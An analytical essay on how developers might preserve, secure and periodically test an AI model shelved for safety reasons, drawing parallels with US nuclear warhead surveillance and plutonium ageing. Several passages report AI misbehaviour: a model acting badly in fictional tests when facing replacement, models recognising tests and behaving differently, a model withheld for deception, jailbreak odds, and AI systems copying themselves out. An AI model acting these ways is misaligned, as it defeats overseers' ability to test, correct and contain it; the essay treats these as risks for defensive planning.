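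The serving stack can alter results even when every program works correctly. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine that keeps four significant digits adds 0.4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total of 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Different chips add in different orders, so a model's token scores vary slightly between them. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. The developer should therefore repeat the same tests on the original stack and record how much the results vary, so that a later team can recognise a real change.

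The weapons laboratories face a larger version of this problem. Los Alamos National Laboratory is rewriting its weapons codes because its newest supercomputers rely on graphics processors, which can't run programs written for older chips. The people rewriting the codes still use them regularly, but a shelved model has no regular users, so its records must be complete enough for strangers to rewrite its code for new hardware.

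With the raw transcripts, a reviewer can discover that a score was wrong. In the previous section's illustrative example, the model solved 40 of 200 tasks, a score of 20%. Suppose a reviewer reads the transcripts a year later and finds that a tool crashed in 20 of the failed tasks before the model could finish. If the model would otherwise have solved all 20, its score would have been 30%, which uses up the whole 10-point allowance for missed abilities. If a test used live websites, the developer also needs to save the pages, because they will change.

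Internal activity is the set of numbers that each layer produces for each token as the model runs. For N tokens, L layers, d numbers per token in each layer and b bytes per number, a recording takes up

N × L × d × b bytes

Recording the activity of a model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, would take 2 terabytes for a million tokens, which fits on one ordinary disk. If a rebuilt stack later gives odd answers, engineers can compare its activity with the recording, layer by layer, to find where they first differ. Researchers can also try new analysis methods on the recording without running the model. The recording covers only the chosen texts, so these should include some on which the model misbehaved.

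Later testers need records of failed tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards, from earlier rounds of testing. It could do this only because someone had kept them. Records of unsuccessful attempts to elicit a capability also help a later assessor judge how far to trust a low score. If testers spent two days on prompts and never tried further training, the assessor will trust the score less.

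Interviews should take place before the builders move on to other work, but they can miss details whose importance the builders don't know. The original makers of Fogbank, for example, could not have told an interviewer that a particular impurity mattered. A rehearsal could uncover more. People who took no part in the original work would try to load the model and repeat a sample of the tests from the records alone, while the builders were still there to explain any discrepancy. The NNSA learned something similar from refurbishing an earlier warhead, the W87. In a review cited by GAO, it called for staff to demonstrate processes early and often, and warned against assuming that they could repeat something because they had done it before.

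### What Anthropic has promised to keep

Anthropic's public promises cover part of this list. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or deploys for "significant internal use" for at least as long as it exists. When it retires a model, it will also interview the model about its development and use, write a post-deployment report and preserve both. Its reasons include research on past models, users who value a particular model and the possible welfare of the models. Another reason is safety, since Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in fictional test scenarios when it faced replacement and had no other recourse.

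Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers on request. Anthropic has not promised to do this for every model, because costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it serves. It also cautions that the context of a retirement interview, and the model's trust in the company, can bias the model's answers. Answers from a model that its developer withheld for deception would be even less reliable as testimony, though the transcript would still be a useful sample of its behaviour.

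These promises could fail to cover a shelved model at all. If Anthropic finished a model, found a dangerous fault in testing, and never released it or put it to significant use, the commitment would not require the company to keep the weights. There would also be no post-deployment report, because the model was never deployed. The commitment does not define "significant", so it is unclear whether a week of use by staff would qualify. A restricted release might not count as public. The commitment also doesn't mention tokenizers, serving stacks or earlier checkpoints, although Anthropic may keep more than it has promised.

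Some models may be too dangerous to preserve. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, imagines a deployed model that turns out to have extremely dangerous abilities, for example in making biological weapons. Keeping the weights might be unacceptably reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI system could copy itself out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should not have made a preservation commitment that covers such a case. A reader of the essay suggested keeping the model offline in a secure facility for research, with a fixed date for deletion.

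### Keeping copies without inviting theft

Encrypting a stored file, as OpenAI already does with its checkpoints, makes it useless to anyone without the key. The developer then has to protect the key, and can split it so that nobody holds all of it.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several custodians in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line y = 3x + 7. Three custodians each receive a point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can reconstruct the line and find the key, which is the value of y at x = 0. A single custodian can't work out the key, because infinitely many lines pass through one point. Real systems use enormous numbers and a special form of arithmetic, and they can require three or more custodians by using a curve instead of a line.

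Divided keys protect the file only while it is locked. When staff unlock the weights for a test, the machines hold a usable copy, so an access log should show who unlocked the weights, why, and when they erased the working copy. The log won't cover copies that nobody listed. Before shelving, the developer needs to trace every copy on training machines, in backups and with outside testers, and either delete it or bring it under the same controls.

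Spare copies protect against fires, disk failures and mistakes, but each one is another target for a thief. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 1% chance of accidental loss and a 0.1% chance of theft over ten years, and that these events are independent. With n copies, the chance of losing them all by accident is 0.01ⁿ, and the chance that a thief gets at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of losing all | Chance of at least one theft |
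|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 0.2% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.3% |

Most archives would accept a slightly higher risk of theft in exchange for so much protection against loss. With a dangerous model, theft could do far more harm than loss, so a developer might keep only two copies and rely on regular integrity checks to catch damage to one while the other is still good. Dividing the key among custodians makes a stolen copy less useful, but every copy becomes unreadable if too many custodians lose their shares.

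The rest of the baseline needs protection as well. A transcript may contain a working cyberattack, and a competitor could use a large collection of transcripts to train another model. Los Alamos National Laboratory had to restrict Terrier's files to users with the right clearance and a need to know. A developer could likewise let many staff see software versions and test descriptions, while keeping hazardous transcripts under the same controls as the weights. The strictest controls should also cover any checkpoint from before refusal training, because a thief would not have to remove the refusals.

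## Inspecting at intervals: what sampling can and cannot show

A baseline describes a system as it was on one day. The United States regularly inspects a sample of its warheads to find out whether they still match their baselines, a practice called surveillance. Mueller, in *Surveillance of the future stockpile*, gave this work two aims. Inspectors have to find problems so that engineers can fix them. They also have to provide assurance that there are no problems when they find none, which is much harder.

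### From withdrawal to flight test

The National Academies' *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*, part of a 2002 study of the test ban, describes how the programme withdraws 22 warheads of each type every two years, or 21 if there are fewer than 500 of that type. Choosing them at random keeps the sample from favouring one base, one production year or the warheads easiest to reach.

Technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas take each warhead apart. They inspect the parts and image their interiors, which leaves the parts fit to return to the stockpile. A small number then go on to destructive tests, usually at the site that makes them, so Los Alamos examines pits and detonators (Coggeshall, 2021, *Weapons surveillance*). The programme destroys one set of nuclear components per warhead type each year.

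Most of a warhead's 6,000 or so parts lie outside the nuclear section. Engineers take these parts from about 70% of the withdrawn warheads and test on the ground whether they work. They rebuild the other 30% as "joint test assemblies", replacing the nuclear section with instruments of nearly the same weight and balance. An aircraft then drops the assembly, or a missile carries it, while the instruments radio back what each part does. Depending on the set-up, one flight can test everything from arming to the detonation of the primary's chemical explosive.

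When inspectors find an anomaly that might matter, the laboratories open a "significant finding investigation". Engineers look for its cause, estimate how many other warheads have the same anomaly and calculate whether it would use up the margin at any gate. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) describes one such case. Parts inside the W58, a submarine warhead, had corroded, raising concern that this would reduce its yield. Designers solved the problem without a new nuclear test, using calculations and the results of earlier tests on another weapon with a similar fault.

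Most problems found in US nuclear weapons turn out to be minor. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers most of the weapons' non-nuclear parts, finished a review of thirty years of records in 1994. According to *No Serious Problems* (Mello, 1995), about half of the roughly 300 problems had no effect on reliability, and at least another 40% had only a slight effect. Fewer than one in ten would have cut the chance of reaching the certified yield by 10% or more. The paper was written for an advocacy group that opposed large new spending on the laboratories.

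The laboratories combine the test results into a reliability figure for each type. Suppose the firing set works 99% of the time, the fuze 98% and the neutron generator 99%. If the warhead needs all of them, its reliability is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99, or about 96%. The nuclear section does not lower this figure, because the laboratories have historically certified that it will work with 100% certainty if the parts feeding it do. They base that certainty on old nuclear tests, careful manufacture and inspection, not on a statistical sample of explosions.

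### What 22 warheads can show

The sample size follows from a goal. If at least 10% of the warheads of one type have a flaw, inspectors should have a 90% chance of catching it within two years. When a share p of the warheads is flawed and inspectors examine n of them, the chance that every one they examine is sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of warheads are flawed (p = 0.1) and 22 are inspected (n = 22), the chance of finding no flawed warhead is 0.9²², or about 0.10, so the chance of finding at least one is about 90%. Coggeshall gave the same goal in 2021. Fernandez's 2011 Sandia presentation, *The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero*, calls it the "90-10-3" method and allows up to three years.

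The same formula shows how quickly the method weakens as a flaw gets rarer.

| Share of warheads with the flaw | Chance that 22 inspections catch it | Inspections needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 68% | 45 |
| 1% | 20% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2,302 |

Repeated inspections improve the chance of finding a flaw that has been there from the start. After five cycles, inspectors have examined 110 warheads and have a 67% chance of having found a flaw that affects 1% of them. A planner who can accept one dud in ten may tolerate missing such a flaw for a decade, but the same odds would be unacceptable for a flaw that might cause an accidental explosion.

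The arithmetic also assumes that inspectors will recognise the flaw in any sampled warhead that has it. Some flaws show up only in flight, and only six or seven of the 22 warheads fly, so the chance of catching such a flaw when 10% of warheads have it falls to about half. If the flaw is visible only when someone cuts open a nuclear component, the chance is 19%, because only two sets are destroyed in each cycle.

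At the other extreme, inspection can miss a fault that every warhead shares, although by the formula a single inspection should find it. An inspector compares a warhead with its specification, so a warhead built exactly to a faulty specification passes. The W80, a warhead for an air-launched cruise missile, had such a fault and was ready for deployment when designers exploded one at the coldest temperature it had to withstand. The primary released only a small fraction of the expected energy, too little to set off the secondary. Earlier tests without a nuclear explosion, including some in the cold, had shown no sign of trouble. Miller and colleagues added that the laboratories still could not reproduce the failure in a simulation from basic physics.

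Sampling has therefore never been the only way to find faults. In *Stockpile surveillance*, a review by staff of all three weapons laboratories, Johnson, Keller and colleagues (1996) reported problems in every warhead type they expected to be in the stockpile in 2000. Routine inspections had revealed some, and underground tests, research and ordinary handling of the stockpile had revealed others. Johnson and colleagues expected more problems as the warheads outlasted their original design lives. Simulation can't replace inspections because, as Fernandez points out, it rarely uncovers manufacturing defects.

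Inspection also uses up warheads. Mueller warned that destructive tests would eventually exhaust the provisions for replacing sampled warheads. The problem gets worse as the stockpile shrinks, because a sample of 22 is about 1% of a type with 2,000 warheads but 22% of a type with 100. Fernandez proposed replacing the fixed rule with the mix of flight, laboratory and component tests that would reduce risk most for the money available.

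### The W47

The W47 armed the first Polaris missiles, which American submarines carried from 1960. Its designers had trouble making it safe if its explosive went off at a single point. In a test shortly before the United States stopped testing in 1958, such a detonation released energy equal to 100 tons of TNT; today's limit is four pounds. The moratorium lasted until 1961, so the designers could not run the tests that a safer design would have needed.

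The designers added a mechanical device instead. They put a wire containing boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons, inside the hollow pit to prevent a chain reaction. A small motor was to pull the wire out as the warhead armed itself. In storage, the wire tended to become brittle, and it could then break or jam with part of it still inside, which would have made the warhead a dud.

Inspectors discovered this by sampling. Miller and colleagues report that the mechanism did not finish arming in many of the warheads the inspectors withdrew, and that the number of duds was rising with age. One later estimate was that between 50% and 75% would have failed. Sampling is very likely to detect a fault this common. If half of all warheads have it, the chance that 22 working tests all miss it is about one in four million.

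A full nuclear test was much less informative. On 6 May 1962 a submarine in the Pacific fired a Polaris missile with a live W47, which exploded at its full design yield of about 600 kilotons. A stockpile in which half the warheads were duds would produce that result half the time. Technicians had also modified the warhead before the flight, so it may not have been typical of the rest.

Inspection had found the fault, and the laboratories fixed it by replacing the primary with one that was safe without the wire. The designers wanted a nuclear test before they would trust the new design, so the laboratories exploded a warhead to certify it.

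### The 1987 dispute

In March 1987 six members of Congress asked the Livermore laboratory to have Ray Kidder, a senior physicist there, assess whether past faults proved that the United States had to keep testing. Livermore agreed, and also had three managers, Miller, Brown and Alonso, write a separate report. The two reports drew opposite conclusions from largely the same cases.

Of the 41 designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958, Miller and colleagues counted 15 that had needed nuclear tests after deployment to identify or resolve a problem. In three-quarters of these cases, they wrote, nuclear tests had revealed the problem. They counted designs rather than faults, so the figure does not show how each fault was found. For example, they list the W47 among the designs with problems that nuclear tests had uncovered. The test exposed a weakness to the effects of defensive warheads,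 but the jammed wires were found through sampling.

Kidder's report, *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), reviewed 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited and concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile of the day. As Mello summarises the reasoning, nine dated from the 1960s and resulted from the rush to build weapons during the moratorium, when designers could not test them properly. The other five arose in the 1980s, also from inadequate testing. In two, nobody had tested the production model, which differed from the prototype. In another two, nobody had tested the weapon after the cold, shock and vibration it would meet on the way to its target. In the last, the W68 submarine warhead, the laboratory had to replace an explosive that no other weapon used and that nobody had tested adequately. In *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test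 bans*, a response to J. W. Rosengren's defence of a 1983 report that favoured testing, Kidder argued that neither finding nor correcting the problems with the W56, W58 and W68 had required a nuclear test.

The two sides disagreed about the W68. Routine surveillance had found that its explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. The laboratory rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive and then exploded one. The yield was lower than the designers had predicted but still acceptable, so Kidder could say the test had been unnecessary. Miller and colleagues thought the test had shown that experienced designers could change a warhead and be wrong about the result, for reasons they still could not explain.

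They also objected to the idea of a "thoroughly tested" weapon. A design usually had fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, far too few to cover every temperature, age and threat. In each of the 15 cases, experts had thought the weapon adequately tested when it entered the stockpile. This is a strong reply to Kidder, because people can often tell that a weapon was inadequately tested only after a test has failed.

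The National Academies mostly sided with Kidder in 2002. They found that almost all the cited problems either had not needed a nuclear test to correct them or resulted from inadequate testing during development. All the failures had appeared within three years of a weapon entering the stockpile. (Kidder made an exception of the W68, which developed problems after more than four years.) The Academies added that nuclear tests had never served as statistical monitoring of the stockpile. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories exploded about one stockpile weapon a year, nearly always a newly built one.

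Kidder had the better case about the stockpile of 1987, since old designs with their early faults removed are a poor guide to new failures. But both reports imply that inspection is poor at finding faults in a design that hasn't been tested enough. A model withheld weeks after it was finished is more like a warhead from the moratorium years than the mature stockpile Kidder was defending. Later checks of the file won't find a fault that the tests before shelving missed.

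### Faults that build up between tests

The wires in W47 warheads jammed in storage, and nobody knew until someone tried to arm one. Reliability engineers see the same pattern in fire pumps, emergency generators and other standby equipment, which can fail unnoticed and stay failed until the next test.

Let λ be the number of failures per year and τ the time between tests, in years. When λτ is small, it is roughly the chance of a failure in one interval. A failure is equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so on average it goes unnoticed for half of it. The average share of time for which the system would not work if somebody needed it, its unavailability, is therefore

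U_avg ≈ λτ / 2

With 0.1 failures a year and yearly tests, this gives 0.1 × 1 / 2, or 5%. Testing twice as often would halve it. If nobody tests for five years, the chance that the system has failed by the end is

1 − e^(−λt) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

These formulas assume a constant failure rate, immediate repair and a test that finds every fault without causing new ones. Real tests are less thorough. If a yearly test can detect only 80% of possible faults, the detectable ones add about 4% to the average unavailability. The rest occur at a rate of 0.02 a year and accumulate, so after ten years there is an 18% chance that one of them has disabled the system, even though it has passed every test.

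The equipment and people around a model can fail in this way, though its weights don't. A software update might disable the alarm for when a test machine connects to a network, or a custodian might lose a share of the encryption key. Losing a key share usually only makes the model inaccessible. A disabled alarm is more serious, because staff would start a risky run believing that it worked. So a developer should test each safeguard on a fixed schedule and also just before every run, for example by making a harmless connection and checking that the alarm sounds.

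### Checking the file

A developer can check every stored copy of a model completely, so it doesn't need to sample them. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint, and the chance that an accidentally damaged file would still have the same fingerprint is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A model with a trillion two-byte weights takes up 2 terabytes, which a machine reading a gigabyte a second can check in a little over half an hour.

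For the file claim, a matching hash is far stronger evidence than anything available for a warhead, provided the developer keeps the original hash somewhere that a person who can alter the weights cannot reach. Otherwise, that person could replace both. Attackers have broken older methods such as MD5, so for long storage it is sensible to record hashes from two different methods. The tokenizer, the serving code and any monitoring model need their own hashes. The developer can also hash the encrypted weights, which lets staff check the file every month without decrypting it. That check wouldn't reveal a lost key, so someone should occasionally confirm that the custodians can still decrypt the file.

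A matching hash gives no information about behaviour. If a model misled its testers or had an unnoticed fault when it was shelved, a perfect copy will have the same problem. In stockpile terms, the hash confirms that the product matches its specification, a kind of check that the W80 also passed.

### Sampling situations instead of copies

Every copy of a model has the same weights, so running a thousand copies on one task reveals no more than running one copy on it a thousand times. An inspector who wants to know how often the model misbehaves has to sample situations, which vary in the request, the tools, the length of the task and the random choices the software makes among likely tokens.

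The warhead formula still applies, with n as the number of prompts and p as the rate of failure. Suppose a model gets through n prompts without a failure. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set the chance of such a clean result at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. For 3,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. A single failure in the 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million prompts without a failure.

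The result is only as good as the sample, and several things can spoil it:

- Repetition. If the 3,000 prompts are variations on 30 situations, and the model handles all the versions of a situation alike, the real sample size is 30 and the limit is about 10%.
- Missed failures. A grader who recognises only half the failures doubles the limit to 0.2%.
- Uneven coverage. With 300 prompts for each of ten kinds of task, the limit for any one kind is 1%, even though it is 0.1% for the whole set.
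- Recognition. If the model can tell a test from real work, the limit applies only to how it behaves in tests.

A model's recognition that it is being tested is the hardest of these problems to correct, because more prompts of the same kind won't help. A warhead flaw that appears only in flight is a similar problem, but engineers can at least test the warhead in flight.

A shelved model also has no customer requests to sample, as a released model does, so its testers have to decide which situations to test. Weapons designers dealt with a similar difficulty by testing at the hottest and coldest temperatures a warhead might be exposed to. For a model withheld for deception, the equivalent extremes might be long tasks that can't be finished, or reports that nobody seems likely to check. Focusing on such cases makes a fault easier to find, but the failure rate in them doesn't estimate the rate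 in ordinary use.

An average rate is even less useful against someone who is looking for failures. If one prompt in a thousand gets past a model's refusals, an attacker who tries a thousand unrelated prompts has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse that prompt, and it will work on every copy of the model. Researchers have methods for forecasting failures too rare to appear in a sample this size, but these forecasts are extrapolations.

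A warhead is worth inspecting again each year because it may have deteriorated, but repeating the same prompts on a model with unchanged weights mainly checks the serving stack. If the answers differ from the baseline by more than the variation recorded before shelving, something around the model has probably changed. Only new prompts add evidence about the model itself, and their results can be combined with those from earlier years. A developer that runs 3,000 new prompts a year for five years without a failure can lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% after the first year to 0.02% after the fifth.

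When a prompt produces a failure, every copy of the model is affected, so investigators need to find out how many other situations would trigger the same behaviour. They could change one detail at a time, such as the tool, the wording or the apparent level of supervision, and see when the failure disappears. But each variation requires another run of the model, which its developer has decided to run as little as possible.

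## What ages in a warhead, and what ages around a model

Ageing studies try to predict faults before there is anything for inspectors to find. The weapons laboratories have studied the pit most closely because it is very difficult to replace. The United States stopped making pits in quantity in 1989, and GAO reported in 2024 that most of those in the stockpile were at least 30 years old. Scientists can now describe how plutonium ages in some detail, but they are still revising their estimates of how long a pit will last.

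### How plutonium damages itself

A pit consists mainly of plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. So few atoms decay in a human lifetime that the loss of plutonium hardly matters. The damage comes from the energy of each decay. The plutonium atom emits an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and becomes a uranium-235 atom, which recoils and knocks thousands of plutonium atoms out of their places in the crystal. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012), each atom in the metal is knocked out of place about once every ten years.

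About 90% of the displaced atoms return to a normal position within a fraction of a second, which researchers call self-healing. The others leave gaps in the crystal or lodge between their neighbours. The alpha particle picks up two electrons and becomes a helium atom, and over the years the helium collects into tiny bubbles.

Scientists feared two sudden changes. The first was swelling, which happens in some metals inside nuclear reactors when radiation damage builds up and then opens voids. If this happened in a pit, the pit would show little sign of trouble for decades and then rapidly lose its shape. The second was a change in the plutonium's crystal structure. Manufacturers add a little gallium to keep the plutonium in its "delta" form, which bends without breaking. If the metal reverted to its denser, more brittle "alpha" form, its volume would change by nearly 20%.

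The composition changes too, but physicists can calculate that accurately. About 0.5% of the alloy is plutonium-241, half of which turns into americium in 14.4 years. *Pit Lifetime*, a JASON review by Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), estimated that pits would last from several hundred to more than a thousand years if nothing else changed. The crystal damage is harder to predict. After a sample had spent eight years at room temperature, Los Alamos researchers found its stiffness changing by 0.2% a year, about 70 times the rate at which its atoms decay. Migliori (2016), in *In Their Own Words*, attributed this to defects that accumulate as each decay briefly melts a patch of metal, which then resolidifies imperfectly.

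### Ageing a sample faster than the stockpile

To study decades of plutonium aging in less time, Livermore researchers mixed 7.5% plutonium-238 into plutonium samples. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of 87 years, so it decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239. The mixture accumulates radiation damage 16 times as fast as weapons-grade plutonium. By 2012, the oldest spiked samples, made about 11 years earlier, had reached an equivalent age of 150 years.

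The method assumes that many decays in a short time do the same damage as an equal number spread over decades. Self-healing could undermine this assumption because it depends on time and temperature. If damage built up 16 times as fast while the metal healed at its usual rate, a spiked sample would look worse than a naturally aged pit. The researchers keep the spiked samples warmer to speed up the healing too, but heat may not accelerate every process in the metal by the same factor.

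A central question for Hemley and colleagues was whether spiked plutonium resembles naturally aged plutonium. They found similar changes in density and strength, which supports the method. Migliori wrote of "difficulties" in drawing conclusions from spiked mixtures, and described a way around them. The Los Alamos team could detect natural ageing within hours by measuring the resonant frequencies of a piece of plutonium to about one part in a hundred million. This directly measures how fast the metal is changing today, but only the spiked samples give any indication of its condition at 150 years old.

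### How the estimates changed

*An Overview of Plutonium Aging* (Martz, Clark and colleagues, 2003) sets out the laboratories' plan. Researchers would measure the metal's properties when new, identify the signs of ageing, speed up the ageing where possible, and measure old material to correct their models. They would also decide how much change was acceptable, and a pit's lifetime would end when some property reached that limit.

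For a proposed pit factory, the NNSA initially put the minimum replacement age of plutonium pits at 45 to 60 years. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy, noted that this estimate was extrapolated from 42-year-old pits. In November 2006 the NNSA announced that the laboratories now put the minimum at 85 years for most pits. It added that plutonium was only one concern, since explosives and plastics also age and metal parts corrode.

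Hemley and colleagues, who reviewed the laboratories' work for JASON that year, were more optimistic. They concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the laboratories had a clear remedy for each of the others. They found no sign of void swelling and had theoretical reasons to doubt it would ever occur.

A lifetime of this kind ends when the margin no longer exceeds the uncertainty, which may be long before the metal fails. Hemley and colleagues assumed that ageing changes performance at a steady rate S, with a possible error of δS in that rate. In the simplest version, the margin shrinks by S each year and the uncertainty grows by δS:

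M(t) = M₀ − S × t
U(t) = U₀ + δS × t

Setting the two equal gives the lifetime

T = (M₀ − U₀) / (S + δS)

An imaginary pit has a margin of 30 units and an uncertainty of 15, and it loses 0.1 units of margin a year, with an error of 0.05 in that rate. Its calculated lifetime is (30 − 15) / (0.1 + 0.05), or 100 years. A second pit has the same plutonium but starts with a margin of 18, so it lasts only 20 years. This explains why Hemley and colleagues considered ageing less important than managing the margins that warheads have from the start. If research halved the error in the ageing rate, the first pit's calculated lifetime would rise to 120 years without any change in the metal.

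Livermore's results from 2012 were also reassuring. Samples with an equivalent age of 150 years showed no void swelling, and their helium bubbles had stopped growing at one or two nanometres across. The researchers expected a pit to expand by only about 0.25% in a century. The metal grew stronger but more brittle. However, these were mostly gentle laboratory tests, and Hemley and colleagues had already warned that slow strength tests might reveal little about how the metal behaves in an implosion. The lack of alarming changes in the samples therefore does not establish that a particular warhead would last 150 years.

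JASON was more cautious in a short letter of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to the Senate. By then, experiments had found age-related changes in both natural and spiked plutonium. The assessments pointed to no impending problem, but JASON warned that the simulation codes might not be valid for old pits. It also thought ageing research had received too little priority over the previous decade, and urged the government to resume pit production as quickly as possible.

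GAO reported in 2024 that the stockpile's pits are now older than any that the United States exploded in an underground test, and that the oldest naturally aged plutonium available is about 65 years old. At Congress's direction, the NNSA drew up a ten-year research plan in 2021, estimated to cost $1 billion.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging*, a summary dated March 2026, reviewed the first half of that plan. The NNSA initially withheld the summary. Before 2010, tests on plutonium as old as the stockpile's had shown no decline in the properties that matter to a weapon. Researchers have since seen some effects of ageing. JASON described the changes as gradual and concluded that they "do not call into question present weapons performance", but gave no new lifetime in years. The laboratories are on track to deliver updated margins and uncertainties for each weapon type, as a function of pit age, by fiscal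 year 2030.

Opponents of new pit factories, such as the campaign group SRS Watch in *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026), argue that these findings remove the case for rapid production. JASON, however, still wanted the country to have some production capability in case of later problems. In *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026), Liang writes only that the findings may complicate the NNSA's case.

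In 2006, 2019 and 2026, JASON found no near-term problem, so confidence in today's pits is well supported. Predictions several decades ahead have weaker support because they depend on how old plutonium behaves at the pressures and speeds of an implosion. JASON wants more subcritical experiments to measure that behavior. It also advised caution with statistical analyses of old data collected for other purposes.

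### The machines and code around a model

A model's weights do not change with age as a warhead's plutonium does through alpha decay, provided the developer keeps checked copies. If confidence in a model weakens while it is shelved, the cause must be outside the file, and it is easiest to measure in the serving stack.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token and should therefore give identical output each time. They tried twelve set-ups, varying the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together (the batch size). One model's accuracy on a 30-question mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three questions. On a 500-question test, the deviation was about 1 point. When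 the researchers stored each number in 32 bits instead of 16, which reduces rounding, that model's variation on the competition vanished.

Public AI services give different answers to the same request because the batch size, the number of requests processed together, varies. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how a busy server uses larger batches, which can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. According to a forum summary of the paper, standard software gave 80 different answers to a single prompt in 1,000 attempts. With code that fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The developer of a shelved model can avoid much of this problem more simply by fixing the batch size, since it isn't serving the public.

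Replacing the whole serving program makes a bigger difference. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights on the same hardware with five popular serving programs and a reference version. One model's score on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 points. A single program caused most of that gap, and the other scores were within about 5 points of each other. The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points. Of the 200 serving programs they surveyed, 44 had received no updates for six months. A team that opens a model shelved for several years may be unable to buy a machine that runs the original program.

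Some apparent changes in safety are grading errors. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch conditions could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. An automatic grader flagged many changes in three small models, but a human reviewer who checked 63 of them found that only 17 were real. After correction, the rate of change was about 0.16%. In a follow-up test of 55 suspect cases, code that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size removed every change. These experiments all used models far smaller than the ones a developer would shelve for safety, so the numbers don't transfer directly to shelved models.

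Large commercial models have had worse trouble. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes faults that degraded Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers with the wrong configuration. The error affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% at its worst after an unrelated change to how the company spread traffic between servers. A second fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers.

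The third fault is the most instructive for long storage. Two parts of the software ran at different numerical precision, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable, and the right token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround for a related bug in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper error that it had been hiding. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists Claude Opus 3 among the affected models. That model had been on sale since March 2024, and new code made its answers worse without changing its weights.

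Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints drew attention to the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) also noted discussion of how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding tool to three changes in the software around the models. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. The bug got past human reviewers, automated reviewers and tests. The instruction passed several weeks of testing, and only a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

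A shelved model has no users to report faults like these. Because such faults mostly make a model perform worse, its assessors could underestimate how well the same weights would perform for a thief with working software. The best protection is to compare the model's internal activity on a rebuilt software stack with the baseline recordings before trusting any score.

### Better ways to draw out old abilities

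People may be able to get more out of a model after it is shelved, simply by letting it work for longer. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found in 2026 that models solved about 8% of its cybersecurity tasks only when it allowed them at least 10 million tokens per task, and some tasks took up to 50 million. On a public set of software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

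In its cybersecurity tests, AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Suppose each doubling adds 2 points for the model in the running example, and its testers stopped at 1 million tokens. An attacker who used 64 million tokens, six doublings more, would gain 12 points, which exceeds the 10 points the developer allowed for missed abilities. A determined attacker could do even better. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls its results a conservative lower bound because the researchers used one simple set of tools and no elaborate search methods.

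Newer models can also help older ones. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had strong models build scaffolds for weaker ones. A scaffold is software that breaks a task into steps, supplies tools and feeds back errors. The scaffolds raised the weaker models' scores without changing their weights, and scores rose further when the builder reasoned more. On one test, the best scaffolds reduced the answers to a set of rules, so part of the gain may have come from the test being predictable. The hardest problems remained difficult even with scaffolds. Still, the models that could build scaffolds for a shelved model get better every year, even though the shelved model itself stays the same.

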